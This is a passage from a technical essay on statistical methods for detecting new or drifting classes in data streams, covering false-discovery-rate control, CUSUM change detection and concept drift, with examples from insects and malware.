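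None of this prevents high recall on a common class from masking failures on a rare one. To reveal those failures, users have to report recall separately for each class, which requires an expert to identify the aliens. Even if the detector catches every alien in a test, showing with 95% confidence that recall for one class is at least 95% takes 59 independent examples. Showing this for 20 classes, with 95% confidence that all 20 statements hold, takes 117 examples of each, or 2,340 in total. If a class has arrived in only one burst, its members may share a life stage and a site, so 117 specimens may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones.

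Recall on past alien classes also does not guarantee the same recall on a class that has not yet arrived. Each past class counts as one observation for predicting recall on a new one, however many images it supplied. If BugID had caught at least 90% of the images in each of the ten alien classes in its test, the researchers could have concluded with 95% confidence only that it would do as well on at least 74% of classes, assuming future classes came from the same source.

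## How do bursts and long quiet stretches affect false-alarm control?

Bursts undermine the recall guarantee, which assumes that aliens are independent of one another. The false-alarm guarantee does not assume this, but in the setting that Hennhöfer and Preisach analyse, it does require nominal items to be independent of each other and of the calibration set.

Suppose the Benjamini–Hochberg rule raises k alarms in a batch of m items at a 10% target. A nominal item is among them only if its p-value is at most 10% × k/m, which happens with at most that probability. The item then makes up 1/k of the alarms. Multiplying the two gives at most 10%/m, whatever the value of k. A burst of aliens can increase k and so loosen the p-value limit for nominal items, but each false alarm then makes up a smaller share of the total.

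This simple argument needs independent p-values, but conformal p-values are dependent because they share a calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a weaker condition that is sufficient. Roughly, learning that a nominal item has a higher p-value must never make high p-values elsewhere in the batch less likely. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* shows that sharing n calibration items creates a correlation of 1/(n + 2) between two nominal p-values, or about 0.001 for n = 1,000. Even a correlation this small can invalidate other procedures. Fisher's test, which combines all the p-values into a single test of the batch, has a false positive rate of 20.5% instead of 5% when a large batch is three times the size of the calibration set.

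### Repeated images of known animals

Bursts of nominal items are more dangerous. Suppose a laboratory photographs every insect 20 times, and the 20 images get almost the same score. The calibration set contains 1,000 images of 50 nominal insects, and the batch contains 1,000 images of 50 other nominal insects and no aliens. The highest-scoring of the 100 insects is equally likely to be in either set. If it is in the batch, all 20 of its images get the lowest possible p-value, 1/1,001, which is below the limit of 0.002 for the 20th p-value. The rule raises at least 20 false alarms in about half of these batches, although the target is 10%.

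This failure occurs because the calibration set holds only 50 independent insects. If it held 1,000 different insects and only the batch contained repeats, exact copies would still meet the condition on dependence, so the FDR would stay within 10%, though false alarms would come 20 at a time. The standard proofs do not cover images that are similar but not identical. Keeping one image per insect avoids the problem if the insects are independent.

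### Spread-out and concentrated aliens

Bursts of aliens can help detection, because the rule needs several low p-values in the same batch. Hennhöfer and Preisach report that, with 1,000 calibration items, a perfect detector had 3.1% power when a batch of 1,000 contained five aliens and 100% power when it contained ten. The table's values are calculated by applying these figures to 50 aliens in ten batches, rather than measured in an experiment.

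| Where the 50 aliens are | Aliens in each affected batch | Average number found |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over ten batches | 5 | 1.6 |
| Spread over five batches | 10 | 50 |
| All in one batch | 50 | 50 |

The rule's power therefore depends on where the boundaries between batches fall. It finds all 12 aliens in a burst if they arrive in one batch, but its power is only about 6% if midnight splits them into two groups of six.

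When aliens are concentrated in a few batches, the share of false alarms across all batches can exceed the target that each batch meets. Suppose the calibration set has 9,999 items, and 100 batches contain 50 perfectly separated aliens, all in one batch. Each of the other 99 batches has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, and together they produce about 13 false alarms on average. The batch with the aliens adds about five. More than a quarter of all the alarms are false, even though every batch meets the 10% target. *Breakpoint based online anomaly detection* (2024) proves that a modified Benjamini–Hochberg rule controls the share of false alarms over an infinite series, but the theorem assumes a uniform proportion of anomalies, which bursts violate.

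### Deciding on one item at a time

A warning system often has to decide on each item as it arrives, without knowing how many will follow. Online false discovery rate (FDR) rules compare each p-value with a cut-off that depends on earlier alarms. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (Ramdas, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes these cut-offs as spending from a budget.

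Testing a nominal item at a cut-off of 1% adds at most 0.01 to the expected number of false alarms, so the sum of all cut-offs so far is a cautious estimate of that number. To meet a 10% target, LORD++ keeps this sum to at most a tenth of the number of alarms, which it counts as one until the first alarm occurs. The budget for the cut-offs can start at 0.05. The first alarm adds 0.05 and every later alarm adds 0.1. Fixed weights determine how quickly the cut-offs use up each amount. The original proof requires independent p-values, but *e-GAI* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 proof that extends it to the positive dependence described above.

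Ramdas and colleagues identify two ways this budget can fail. In "alpha-death", a long quiet stretch uses up the budget, so the rule misses the aliens that follow. In "piggybacking", a burst builds up such a large budget that the rule tests later nominal items too leniently.

The next table shows both failures for a simplified rule that spreads each deposit evenly over the next 100 items. Every alien has a p-value of 0.01%.

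| Stream | Items | Cut-off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet stretch first | 1–100, nominal | 0.05% | No alarm (95% likely) |
| | 101–150, aliens | 0 | All 50 missed |
| Burst first | 1–50, aliens | Rises from 0.05% to 4.9% | All 50 found |
| | 51–100, nominal | 5% | 2.5 false alarms on average |
| | 101–150, nominal | Falls from 4.95% to 0.1% | 1.3 false alarms on average |

False alarms also add to the error budget, which brings the average number of false alarms after the burst to about four. At the starting cut-off, the same 100 nominal items would have caused an average of 0.05. Every alarm in that stretch is false, but false alarms make up only 4 of the 54 alarms overall, or 7%, so the rule is still within its target.

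In practice, the cut-off falls gradually and never reaches zero. With the weights that Ramdas and colleagues suggest, a 10% target and no earlier alarms, it is 0.25% for the first item, 0.0019% for the 100th and 0.00018% for the 1,000th. A conformal p-value can be as low as 0.00018% only with about 555,000 calibration items. With 1,000 calibration items, the rule can never raise an alarm unless the first item triggers one.

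### Forgetting old alarms

Ramdas and colleagues propose a different error rate, the *decaying-memory FDR*, which gives recent alarms more weight. It works as follows:

1. Choose a decay factor d slightly below 1, such as 0.99.
2. Give an alarm a weight of 1 when it occurs, and multiply the weight by d with each new item. At d = 0.99, the weight halves about every 69 items.
3. Divide the total weight of the false alarms by the total weight of all alarms, or by 1 if that total is smaller than 1.
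4. Keep the expected value of this ratio below the target.

In the burst example, suppose the four false alarms come at items 60, 80, 100 and 120. At item 150, the 50 true alarms have a total weight of 14.5 and the false ones 2.2. False alarms then make up 13% of the total weight, compared with 7% of the unweighted count. To control the weighted share, the rule also shrinks old deposits, so a past burst has less influence on later cut-offs.

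In a simulation of 1,000 mostly anomalous items followed by 1,000 mostly nominal ones, the decaying-memory FDR of ordinary LORD++ jumped after the change. The version with d = 0.99 smoothed out much of this jump but detected fewer anomalies in the second half.

In another simulation, with 1% anomalies, the decaying version still ran out of budget and found nothing more. Ramdas and colleagues therefore let the rule stop testing when the budget is nearly gone, wait until the total weight of past alarms falls below 0.1, and then start again. With d = 0.99, the weight of a single alarm takes about 230 items to fall that far.

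Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, object that a paused rule misses even the most extreme anomalies, and that no proof covers the error rate after a restart. They instead keep the cut-off above a fixed minimum. If the cut-off is always c, the weighted costs of all past tests never exceed c/(1 − d), because old costs fade too. They also add a constant η to the denominator of the weighted share. The minimum cut-off is then

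target × η × (1 − d).

For a 10% target, η = 1 and d = 0.99, this is 0.1%. With 1,000 calibration items, the lowest possible p-value is just below that, so an alarm remains possible however long the quiet stretch lasts.

When p-values depend on recent earlier ones, Rebjock and colleagues delay each deposit by L items, where L is the range of the dependence. If L is at least 20, twenty similar images of a known insect cannot loosen the cut-off for one another. This version controls only a modified error rate, which is the expected weight of false alarms divided by the sum of η and the expected weight of all alarms.

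### What the weaker promise gives up

If a stream contains no aliens, every alarm is false. Ordinary FDR control at 10% then means that the chance of even one alarm by any given date is at most 10%. The decaying version allows false alarms to continue indefinitely. At a cut-off of 0.1%, a nominal stream produces about one false alarm per 1,000 items. The total weight of these alarms averages 0.1, so the decaying-memory FDR is at most 10%.

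Rare aliens change this only a little. Suppose α = 0.001 and a perfect detector processes 100,000 items. The minimum cut-off catches all 100 aliens and flags about 100 nominal items, so about half the alarms are false, against a target of 10%. The deposits from these alarms would add a few more false alarms.

Rebjock and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulated streams of 20,000 items, with between 0.01% and 90% anomalies. As anomalies became rarer, the power of the standard rules fell to zero, while the decaying rules kept detecting a substantial share. The decaying-memory FDR stayed under control, but the ordinary share of false alarms rose. The decaying rules gave roughly the same trade-off between missed anomalies and false alarms as a fixed cut-off, but they let the user set a target in advance.

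A test on server data, where 4.16% of time points were anomalous, gave less clear evidence. Both the standard and the decaying rules missed the ordinary FDR target by some margin but came closer to the decaying FDR target. The researchers took the smallest p-value across all the measurements at each time point, which makes normal points look too anomalous unless the p-values are corrected for the number of measurements.

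Neither kind of guarantee necessarily holds on a date that the user chooses based on the alarms. For example, the usual online guarantee does not apply at the time of the hundredth alarm, as *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (2024) points out. A scientist who reviews the alarms whenever many have just arrived is choosing dates this way.

### Newer rules

Recent work mostly tries to allow more dependence without losing too much power. Zhang and colleagues replace p-values with *e-values*, non-negative numbers that average at most 1 for nominal items, given the past decisions. A cut-off of 1% means raising an alarm at an e-value of 100 or more, which a nominal item reaches at most 1% of the time. The e-values may depend on one another, but they must be constructed to account for past decisions. For example, if one image of an odd-looking stonefly has just triggered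 an alarm, the e-value for the next image of it must still average at most 1.

The main rule, e-LORD, allocates a fraction of the remaining false-alarm budget to each item and multiplies the resulting cut-off by one plus the number of past alarms. On half-hourly counts of New York taxi passengers, with a 10% false-alarm target, it raised 47 alarms, of which 8.5% fell outside five known disruptions such as a snowstorm. An earlier e-value rule raised 33 alarms, of which 6.1% fell outside them.

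Zhang and colleagues also propose a decaying version to remedy exhaustion. It controls a stricter form of the decaying-memory FDR, which omits the minimum of 1 in the denominator, so an alien-free stream again has at most a 10% chance of any alarm by a given date. But alarms never replenish the budget. With the settings of their main simulation, only about 0.7% of the budget remains after a quiet stretch of 500 items. Past alarms can multiply the cut-off by at most 1/(1 − d), so with fixed settings the cut-off still shrinks towards zero.

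An older alternative, *Structure-Adaptive Sequential Testing for Online False Discovery Rate Control* (2020), uses the local pattern of the stream to estimate how likely each item is to be nominal. It always keeps some budget in reserve, so the budget doesn't run out and past alarms still count.

In *SCORE*, Kuang, Gang and Xia (2026) recover evidence that e-value rules normally waste. At a cut-off of 1%, e-values of 100 and 1,000 both use 0.01 of the budget. Their method returns part of this amount for e-values between 100 and 101, and all of it for e-values of 101 or more. They prove that these returns never lower a cut-off and that the ordinary FDR guarantee still holds. Most of the returned budget comes from alarms, so the method helps most during bursts and returns little when no e-value crosses its cut-off, as in a long quiet stretch.

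## How long does a slowly growing class go undetected?

A ramp begins with almost no aliens, unlike a burst, which brings many at once. Suppose an unfamiliar mayfly starts to colonise a stream. Its share of the catch rises slowly from zero, while the features that the detector measures in each mayfly stay the same.

If the scientists collected their mixture sample before the first mayfly arrived, they set the threshold without any data on mayflies, so the recall guarantee doesn't cover mayflies. A new sample collected while mayflies are becoming more common would have no single α, and it would have to be impractically large while they are still rare.

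Although the scientists can't promise to detect 95% of the mayflies from the start, they can promise to notice fairly soon that the catch has changed. This promise combines an upper limit on the average detection delay with a lower limit on the *average run length*, the average number of items before a false alarm when nothing has changed. The alarm applies to the stream as a whole and doesn't identify the mayflies.

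### Adding up weak evidence

The standard procedure is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which E. S. Page published in 1954. It works as follows:

1. For each item, compute how many times more likely its anomaly score is after the change than before it, and take the logarithm.
2. Add this number to a running total.
3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h.

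Suppose a detector flags 5% of nominal items and 74% of mayflies. If mayflies suddenly make up 1% of the catch, the share of flagged items rises from 5% to 5.69%. Each flagged item adds ln(5.69/5), or about 0.13, to the total, and each unflagged item subtracts about 0.007. The total falls by about 0.0005 per item on average before the change, so it keeps returning to zero, and rises by about 0.0005 per item on average afterward.

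*Non-Parametric Quickest Mean Change Detection* (Liang and Veeravalli, 2021) includes a proof that the average run length, the mean number of items before a false alarm, is at least e^h for an alarm threshold h. A threshold of 13.8 therefore guarantees an average run length of at least about a million items. After the change, the detection statistic rises by an average of KL per item, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions, so the average delay in detecting an abrupt change is roughly h/KL items.

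For a small alien fraction and overlapping scores, there is a simple approximation:

KL ≈ α²χ²/2.

Here χ² measures how much alien scores differ from nominal ones. It is the average of (fₐ/f₀ − 1)² over nominal items, where f₀ and fₐ are the nominal and alien score densities. The detector above only flags items or doesn't, so its χ² is (0.74 − 0.05)²/(0.05 × 0.95), or about 10. The approximation follows from two results in *On f-Divergences* (2018). Diluting the aliens to a share α multiplies χ² by α², and KL is about half of χ² when the differences are small.

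With α = 0.01, the evidence per item is 0.01² × 10/2 = 0.0005, so the average delay is 13.8/0.0005, or about 27,600 items. About 276 mayflies pass in that time. Chance typically shifts the delay by about 10,000 items in either direction.

The rarer the class, the more of its members pass before the alarm. At α = 0.001, each item provides 100 times less evidence, so the alarm comes after about 2.76 million items, including 2,760 mayflies.

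These delays are longer than necessary because the bound e^h is far below the true average run length when each item adds so little evidence. By a standard approximation, the average run length at h = 13.8 is about two billion items. A threshold of 6.2 would reduce it to a million and cut the delay after a jump to 1% from 27,600 items to about 10,500. The scientists would have to find that threshold by simulation, which requires an accurate model of the nominal scores.

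*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) describes a simpler version of CUSUM that uses the scores directly. It subtracts the nominal average and a fixed allowance from each score, then adds the result to the total. The allowance is often half a standard deviation, which is much too large for a ramp. If mayflies score three standard deviations above the nominal average, the total doesn't start to climb on average until they make up about a sixth of the catch.

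### From a jump to a ramp

After an abrupt change, every item contributes the same amount of evidence on average. On a ramp, the first items contribute almost nothing. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, extend the theory to this case. They define a growth function g(n), the total KL accumulated over the first n items after the change. The delay is then approximately the n at which

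g(n) = h.

They also prove that, as false alarms become very rare, no procedure with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case delay, to a first approximation.

Suppose the mayflies' share rises by r per item. After t items it is rt, so the evidence per item is r²t²χ²/2. Adding this up gives g(t) = r²χ²t³/6, and therefore

delay ≈ [6h/(r²χ²)]^(1/3).

Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, found the same cube root for sensor readings that drift steadily up or down, and it closely matched their simulations. They also tested the shortcut of tracking the change from one reading to the next, which turns a slope into a simple jump. This doubles the variance of the noise, and in simulated aircraft-engine data it made an obvious drift almost invisible.

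If the share reaches 1% over 100,000 items, r is one in ten million and the delay is about 94,000 items. The table compares this ramp with other ways the class could arrive, all with χ² = 10 and h = 13.8.

| How the class arrives | Items before the alarm | Share at the alarm | Aliens that have passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump to 1% | 27,600 | 1% | 276 |
| Ramp to 1% over 10,000 items, then steady | 34,300 | 1% | 293 |
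| Ramp to 1% over 100,000 items | 94,000 | 0.94% | 440 |
| Ramp to 1% over a million items | 436,000 | 0.44% | 950 |
| Starts at 0.01% and doubles every 10,000 items | 76,000 | 2.0% | 281 |

The 100,000-item ramp takes 3.4 times as long to detect as the jump, but only 1.6 times as many aliens pass, because few arrive early in the ramp. In general, when a ramp is eight times slower, detection takes four times as long and twice as many aliens pass.

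Stricter false-alarm control increases the detection delay proportionally less on a ramp than after a jump. Raising the guaranteed average run length from a million items to a trillion doubles h, which doubles the delay after a jump but adds only 26% on a ramp that keeps rising. With exponential growth, the extra delay is half a doubling time, or 5,000 items in the last row.

These figures assume a test designed for the right growth curve. Such a test is more complicated than ordinary CUSUM because it has to compare many possible starting points. The expected share at each item depends on when the ramp began. In one example from Liang and colleagues, the best-supported starting point after two observations is the second, but a large third observation moves it back to the first. The test therefore has to keep a window of recent items that is longer than the expected delay.

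Ordinary CUSUM does nearly as well here if the user tunes it to a small enough share. When it is designed for a jump to 1%, its statistic starts to climb once the share passes 0.5%, and it raises the alarm on the 100,000-item ramp after about 103,000 items. When it is designed for a jump to 5%, the statistic would start to climb only once the share passed 2.5%, which this ramp never reaches.

### What the theory needs to know

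The result of Liang and colleagues rests on several conditions:

- The items are independent of one another.
- The distribution before the change is known and stays the same.
- The growth curve after the change is known, or belongs to a known family with a few unknown parameters.
- The accumulated evidence grows faster than the logarithm of the number of items.

The delay formula also assumes that variation in the evidence is bounded, and it is exact only in the limit as the false-alarm rate approaches zero.

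The requirement that the distribution be known is hard to meet when aliens are rare. In the mayfly example, a 1% share of mayflies raises the rate of flagged items by 0.69 percentage points. If the scientists estimate the nominal rate of 5% from 1,000 clean items, the standard error is also 0.69 points. An estimate that is one standard error too low can therefore make clean items look like a 1% share of mayflies, and CUSUM will raise a false alarm after about 27,600 items. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the 0.69-point increase takes about 100,000 clean items. Even then, a dimming lamp or a change in the familiar species could cause an alarm.

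Repeated images are a problem here too, because they make false alarms more frequent. If every insect has 20 images with identical scores, one flagged insect adds 2.6 to the total instead of 0.13. Six flagged insects close together are then enough to cross a threshold of 13.8. False alarms would occur about every 10,000 images instead of every two billion.

Several methods need less knowledge. Liang and Veeravalli describe a test that uses only the average and variance of the nominal scores, plus a minimum for the average score after the change. A ramp starts below any such minimum, so the delay bound applies only from the moment the average score passes that minimum.

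In *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes*, Hou, Oleyaeimotlagh and colleagues (2023) design the test for the least favourable growth curve when the true curve is unknown. They prove that a test that is optimal for that curve also has the shortest worst-case delay over all the permitted curves. For a class with a fixed appearance, the least favourable curve is the slowest ramp that the scientists want to detect, and they would still have to decide how slow that is.

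Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, detect changes without knowing the nominal distribution. Their method ranks each new item among all earlier ones, much as a conformal p-value does, and looks for a run of unusual ranks that could have begun at any past item. For abrupt changes, they prove that the delay approaches ln(average run length)/KL, the same as for CUSUM with full knowledge of the distributions. This holds when enough items arrive before the change to form a large reference sample.

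Older conformal detectors can be far slower because their running total includes the whole quiet period. In one of the paper's examples, the delay is at least about 9% of the quiet period, so a change after a million items would go unnoticed for at least about 90,000 more. In a simulation with a large shift, the new method was up to about 350 times faster.

The new method of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also limits early false alarms. A procedure can have a large average run length and still often raise a false alarm soon after it starts, if its other runs are very long. With a guaranteed average run length of a million items, their method has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm in the first 10,000.

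Their theory doesn't cover ramps, where aliens gradually enter the reference sample. Suppose the 100,000-item ramp follows 100,000 nominal items. By the time the mayflies' share reaches 0.94%, they make up about 0.23% of all the items so far. The contrast between new and old items is then about a quarter smaller than with a clean reference sample, which makes the ramp harder to detect.

### Simulations and a COVID-19 wave

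Liang and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated readings whose average grew exponentially. The detection delay barely increased as they made false alarms rarer. By their formula, reducing false alarms from one per thousand readings to one per million adds less than one reading to a delay of about 21. Windows of 12, 25 and 100 readings performed almost identically, even though 12 was shorter than the theory requires.

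In another simulation, the average jumped and then slowly returned to normal. Window length mattered much more here, and windows of 15 and 25 readings were too short. In both simulations, a version that estimated the speed of growth or decay performed nearly as well as one that knew it, when the window was long enough.

They also applied the method to daily COVID-19 cases in Wayne County (Michigan), New York City and Hamilton County (Ohio). They estimated the normal level from the 20 days before 15 June 2021 and set the false-alarm rate to one per thousand days. In all three places, the total stayed near zero, then rose almost vertically and crossed the threshold for good around late July.

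This convincingly shows a sharp rise, but it doesn't measure a delay, because nobody knows exactly which day the wave began. Daily case counts are unlikely to be independent, and 20 days is a small sample for estimating the normal level. Liang and colleagues also point out that their growth condition fails here because a wave eventually subsides. They expect the method to work anyway if the alarm comes while cases are still rising.

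Methods that look for a single change can also handle growth and decline poorly. In an example from *A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (2022), standard change-point models detected the start of a gradual change very late and signalled its end too early.

### Data streams with new classes

The CUSUM experiments above monitor a single number. In *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition*, Komorniczak (2026) tested detectors on streams in which new classes appeared among known ones. The paper's new method, OWADD, uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each item and then reconstructs it. Unfamiliar items tend to have larger reconstruction errors.

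OWADD processes the stream in chunks of 200 items. For each chunk, it runs 15 statistical tests, each comparing 30 randomly chosen errors from the chunk with 30 from a reference set of 1,000. It raises an alarm if the chunk's errors are significantly larger in at least five tests.

The experiments used 1,950 synthetic streams of 40,000 items with 50 features each. In 1,800 of them, Komorniczak measured how well seven methods detected changes. These streams had three, five or seven new classes, each making up 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the items while present, and up to four changes in the known classes. New classes were harder to detect than changes in known ones, especially when they made up a small share of the items.

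One measure was the average distance from each true change to the nearest alarm. For OWADD on streams with three new classes, this was 12.1 chunks (about 2,400 items) when the classes overlapped heavily and 3.5 chunks (about 700 items) when they were well separated. The nearest alarm may come before the change, so these distances aren't quite delays. A method that raises alarms constantly would do well on this measure. Komorniczak reports no separate distances for classes with a 5% share.

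The other 150 streams tested whether five methods could pick out the individual aliens when new classes had a 20% share. The table shows the results for streams with five new classes.

| Method | Recall, heavy overlap | False positive rate, heavy overlap | Recall, well separated | False positive rate, well separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWADD | 42.1% | 19.2% | 92.1% | 15.7% |
| ECSMiner (clustering) | 47.3% | 26.9% | 99.6% | 31.4% |
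| MINAS (clustering) | 5.8% | 3.0% | 80.2% | 3.0% |
| One-class support vector machine | 72.7% | 55.2% | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Classifier confidence | 47.1% | 30.5% | 57.9% | 3.1% |

Every new class in these streams appeared suddenly, and Komorniczak leaves gradual change to future work. OWADD would probably have difficulty detecting a slowly growing class, because it tests each chunk separately and doesn't accumulate weak evidence across chunks. If aliens made up 5% of the data, about one in five of its tests would contain none, and at 1% about three in four would contain none.

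Feeding OWADD's flags for individual items into CUSUM would accumulate evidence, but slowly. With h = 13.8 and well-separated classes, the recall and false positive rate in the table imply a delay of about 2,700 items after a jump to 5%. After a jump to 1%, the delay would be over 60,000 items, which is longer than the whole stream. With heavy overlap, even a jump to 5% would take about 33,000 items to detect.

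### Classes that fade before the alarm

A class can also disappear before the evidence reaches the threshold. Suppose the mayflies' share rises to 1% over 25,000 items and falls back to zero over the next 25,000. About 250 mayflies will pass in that time, but the total evidence averages only 8.3, well short of the 13.8 needed, so CUSUM will probably not detect the class.

Average delay is a poor measure when a class can disappear, because an alarm after it has gone may be useless. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) recommends using the probability of an alarm within a fixed period instead. If the mayflies jump to 1% and then vanish, CUSUM with h = 13.8 has roughly a 1% chance of detecting them when they stay for 10,000 items, 60% for 27,600 and 97% for 50,000.

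Tajer and Heydari (2026) prove a general version of this pattern in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*. As the required average run length grows, the chance of detection within the window can approach certainty if the window stays a fixed proportion longer than ln(average run length)/KL. If the window is short and fixed, the chance may fall to zero.

They also designed a test for short windows that combines the evidence for every possible starting point in the window. In one simulation, the average reading jumped by one standard deviation and the alarm had to come within two readings. The table shows the lowest probability of success across several starting times. The Shewhart rule looks only at the latest reading.

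| Average run length | Short-window test | Shewhart rule | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 | 45.5% | 45.2% | 43.2% |
| About 100 | 19.2% | 17.6% | 9.9% |

CUSUM falls behind as false alarms become rarer because it is designed to minimise delay, and an alarm on the third reading doesn't count as a success here. But even a better test is limited by the evidence in the readings. The short-window test succeeded less than a fifth of the time at an average run length of 100, even though the shift was far larger than a 1% share of mayflies would cause.

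A fading class can escape detection without disappearing completely. Liang and colleagues show that detection becomes extremely slow if the evidence per item shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of items since the change. Since the evidence per item depends on the square of the class's share, α, this happens when α shrinks as 1/√n. Aliens then keep arriving indefinitely, but the accumulated evidence grows only as the logarithm of n.

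A class that returns can be detected on a later appearance, but CUSUM soon loses the evidence from the earlier one. If CUSUM is tuned to a 1% share, its total falls by about 0.0005 per nominal item, so a total of 8.3 falls to zero after about 17,000 nominal items. A mayfly that hatches every spring and disappears by summer could go undetected for several years in a row.

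## What if the new class develops out of a known one?

A new class can start out identical to a known one and gradually become different, whereas on a ramp it looks the same throughout and only becomes more common. Suppose a classifier sorts malicious programs into families, and the programmers behind one known family rewrite it a little every week. After a few years, the programs have so little in common with the originals that analysts give them a new family name, so the latest programs are aliens even though the first were nominal items.

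Suppose the classifier receives 1,000 programs of this family a week, and their average anomaly score rises by 0.02 standard deviations a week. Suppose also that the scores follow a bell curve whose width doesn't change. A threshold that flags 5% of the programs in week 0 flags 5.2% in week 1, 13% in week 26 and 27% in week 52. It doesn't flag 95% until about week 165, more than three years after the change began.

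### A class without a first day

The recall guarantee requires a fixed alien distribution, but this family's distribution changes every week. Recall at a given threshold would improve if the scores kept rising, but further revisions could make the programs resemble another known family and lower the scores.

The alien fraction, α, is undefined until someone decides when the new family began. Suppose the family supplies a tenth of all incoming programs. Then α in week 120 is 10% if analysts date the family from week 100, but zero if they date it from week 150. Blanchard and colleagues' convention, which defines α as the smallest share of aliens that can explain the data, doesn't give a useful date. If the scores of all the known families initially follow the same bell curve, α jumps from zero to 10% as soon as the new family changes at all.

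The false-alarm guarantee also depends on the date. An alarm on one of these programs in week 120 is correct if the new family began in week 100 but false if it began in week 150. With the later date, the drifting programs count as nominal in week 120 but are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The date a new class begins is partly a convention because definitions can change while the data stay the same. Lamaakal (2026), in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, calls this "rule-induced concept shift". For example, a bank that lowers its limit for suspicious transactions from 5,000 to 3,000 changes the correct label of a stored transaction of 4,000. Similarly, malware analysts may recognise a new family in week 150 and relabel its programs back to week 100. If the training data included some of those programs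 under the old name, it is debatable whether the new family was absent from training.

### Concept drift and concept evolution

*A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues, 2025) treats concept drift (known classes change) and concept evolution (new classes appear) as separate phenomena. The malware family starts as a case of drift and becomes a case of evolution when analysts add a name to their list, though nothing in the data marks the switch.

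Other researchers, including Webb, Hyde and colleagues in *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015), treat evolution, the appearance of a new class, as a special case of drift. The review *Data Stream Clustering* (2020) also lists new clusters among its examples of drift. It defines incremental drift as items of one class changing step by step into another and the old class disappearing, which fits the malware family well.

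In a true split, part of the old class stays the same, which makes the change harder to notice. If a tenth of the family's programs belong to the changing branch, that branch has to move 0.2 standard deviations a week to shift the family's average by 0.02.

In *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) distinguish incremental drift from gradual drift. In gradual drift, items come from an old and a new distribution, and only the proportions change, as with the mayflies on a ramp. In incremental drift, the distribution itself moves through intermediate stages. The mixture formula behind the recall guarantee can describe every week of a ramp with the same alien curve, Fₐ, and a changing α, but incremental drift would require a new Fₐ every week.

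### How a refreshed reference sample absorbs the change

A monitor can look for change by comparing recent items with a reference sample. The reference may be *fixed*, may *grow* as new items arrive, or may be *rolling*, containing only the most recent past.

In the example, the difference between two weekly averages has a standard error of √(2/1,000), or about 0.045 standard deviations. Successive weeks differ by 0.02 standard deviations, only about 0.45 standard errors. If the monitor compares each week with the one before, its reference moves along with the family. With the alarm threshold at three standard errors, it has about a 13% chance of raising any alarm in half a year.

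By week 26, the family's average has moved 0.52 standard deviations from week 0, or about 11.6 standard errors. A monitor that kept week 0 as its reference would probably have raised an alarm by week 7. The 26 weekly differences contain the same evidence because they add up to the total shift, but a user who keeps that running total is in effect using week 0 as a fixed reference.

The next table compares four references in week 26, with differences given in standard errors. The last column describes a harmless change, in which an update to the scanning software in week 10 raises every later score by 0.2 standard deviations and nothing else happens.

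| Reference | Steady drift from week 0 | Software update in week 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed (week 0) | 11.6 | 4.5 |
| Growing (weeks 0–25) | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| Rolling (weeks 14–25) | 3.9 | 0 |
| Rolling (week 25) | 0.45 | 0 |

The 12-week rolling reference would reveal this drift, but a drift a quarter as fast would produce a difference of only about one standard error. Any rolling reference is unlikely to reveal a drift that is slow enough, however far the family eventually moves. In Webb and colleagues' terms, a rolling reference responds to the *rate* of drift, while a fixed one responds to its *magnitude*, the distance between the start and the end.

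The choice of windows can also distort the size of a change. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, give an example in which an average rises steadily from 0 to 10. If the user splits the data in the middle, the halves average about 2.5 and 7.5, so the change appears half as large as it was.

A growing reference loses evidence of a change as changed items gradually mix with the old ones, though more slowly than a short rolling reference does. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, measured this loss with photographs that suddenly became heavily corrupted. With 20 clean photographs as the initial reference, their fixed-reference method needed 28 corrupted ones to reach an 80% chance of detection, and a growing-reference method needed 176. With 50 clean photographs, they needed 20 and 40. An older fixed-reference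 method did worse than both, probably because it makes a large allowance for error in such a small reference.

They also simulated gradual changes, in which the average rose by 0.015 to 0.05 standard deviations per item. Their method again needed fewer items than the growing-reference method. But even the slowest of these changes was 750 times faster than the drift in the malware example.

### When known classes drift harmlessly

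A fixed reference also raises alarms about harmless changes. After the software update in the table, the family stays 4.5 standard errors from week 0, so the alarm continues until someone replaces the reference. If the family is also drifting, replacing the reference discards the evidence of that drift.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes this problem in monitors for AI safety classifiers. Its reference set is 500 scores from harmless inputs. The false-alarm guarantee assumes that later harmless inputs are exchangeable with those inputs, but ordinary changes in what users write violate that assumption.

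As a remedy, *WATCH* (2025) proposes a monitor that adjusts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm if a change is harmful or too extreme to adjust to. This would help with the software update. But a class that is slowly splitting off begins as a mild change, so the monitor might adjust to it as well.

Another remedy is to use both a fixed and a moving reference. *Q-TRACE* (Chongder, 2026) does this for quantum key distribution, in which two parties create a secret key by exchanging pulses of light. The monitor checks the receiver's statistics for signs of an attack. Slow, harmless drift in the equipment weakens the tests that use the fixed reference. An attacker who increases the interference slowly can evade the moving reference, but the fixed one eventually reveals the attack.

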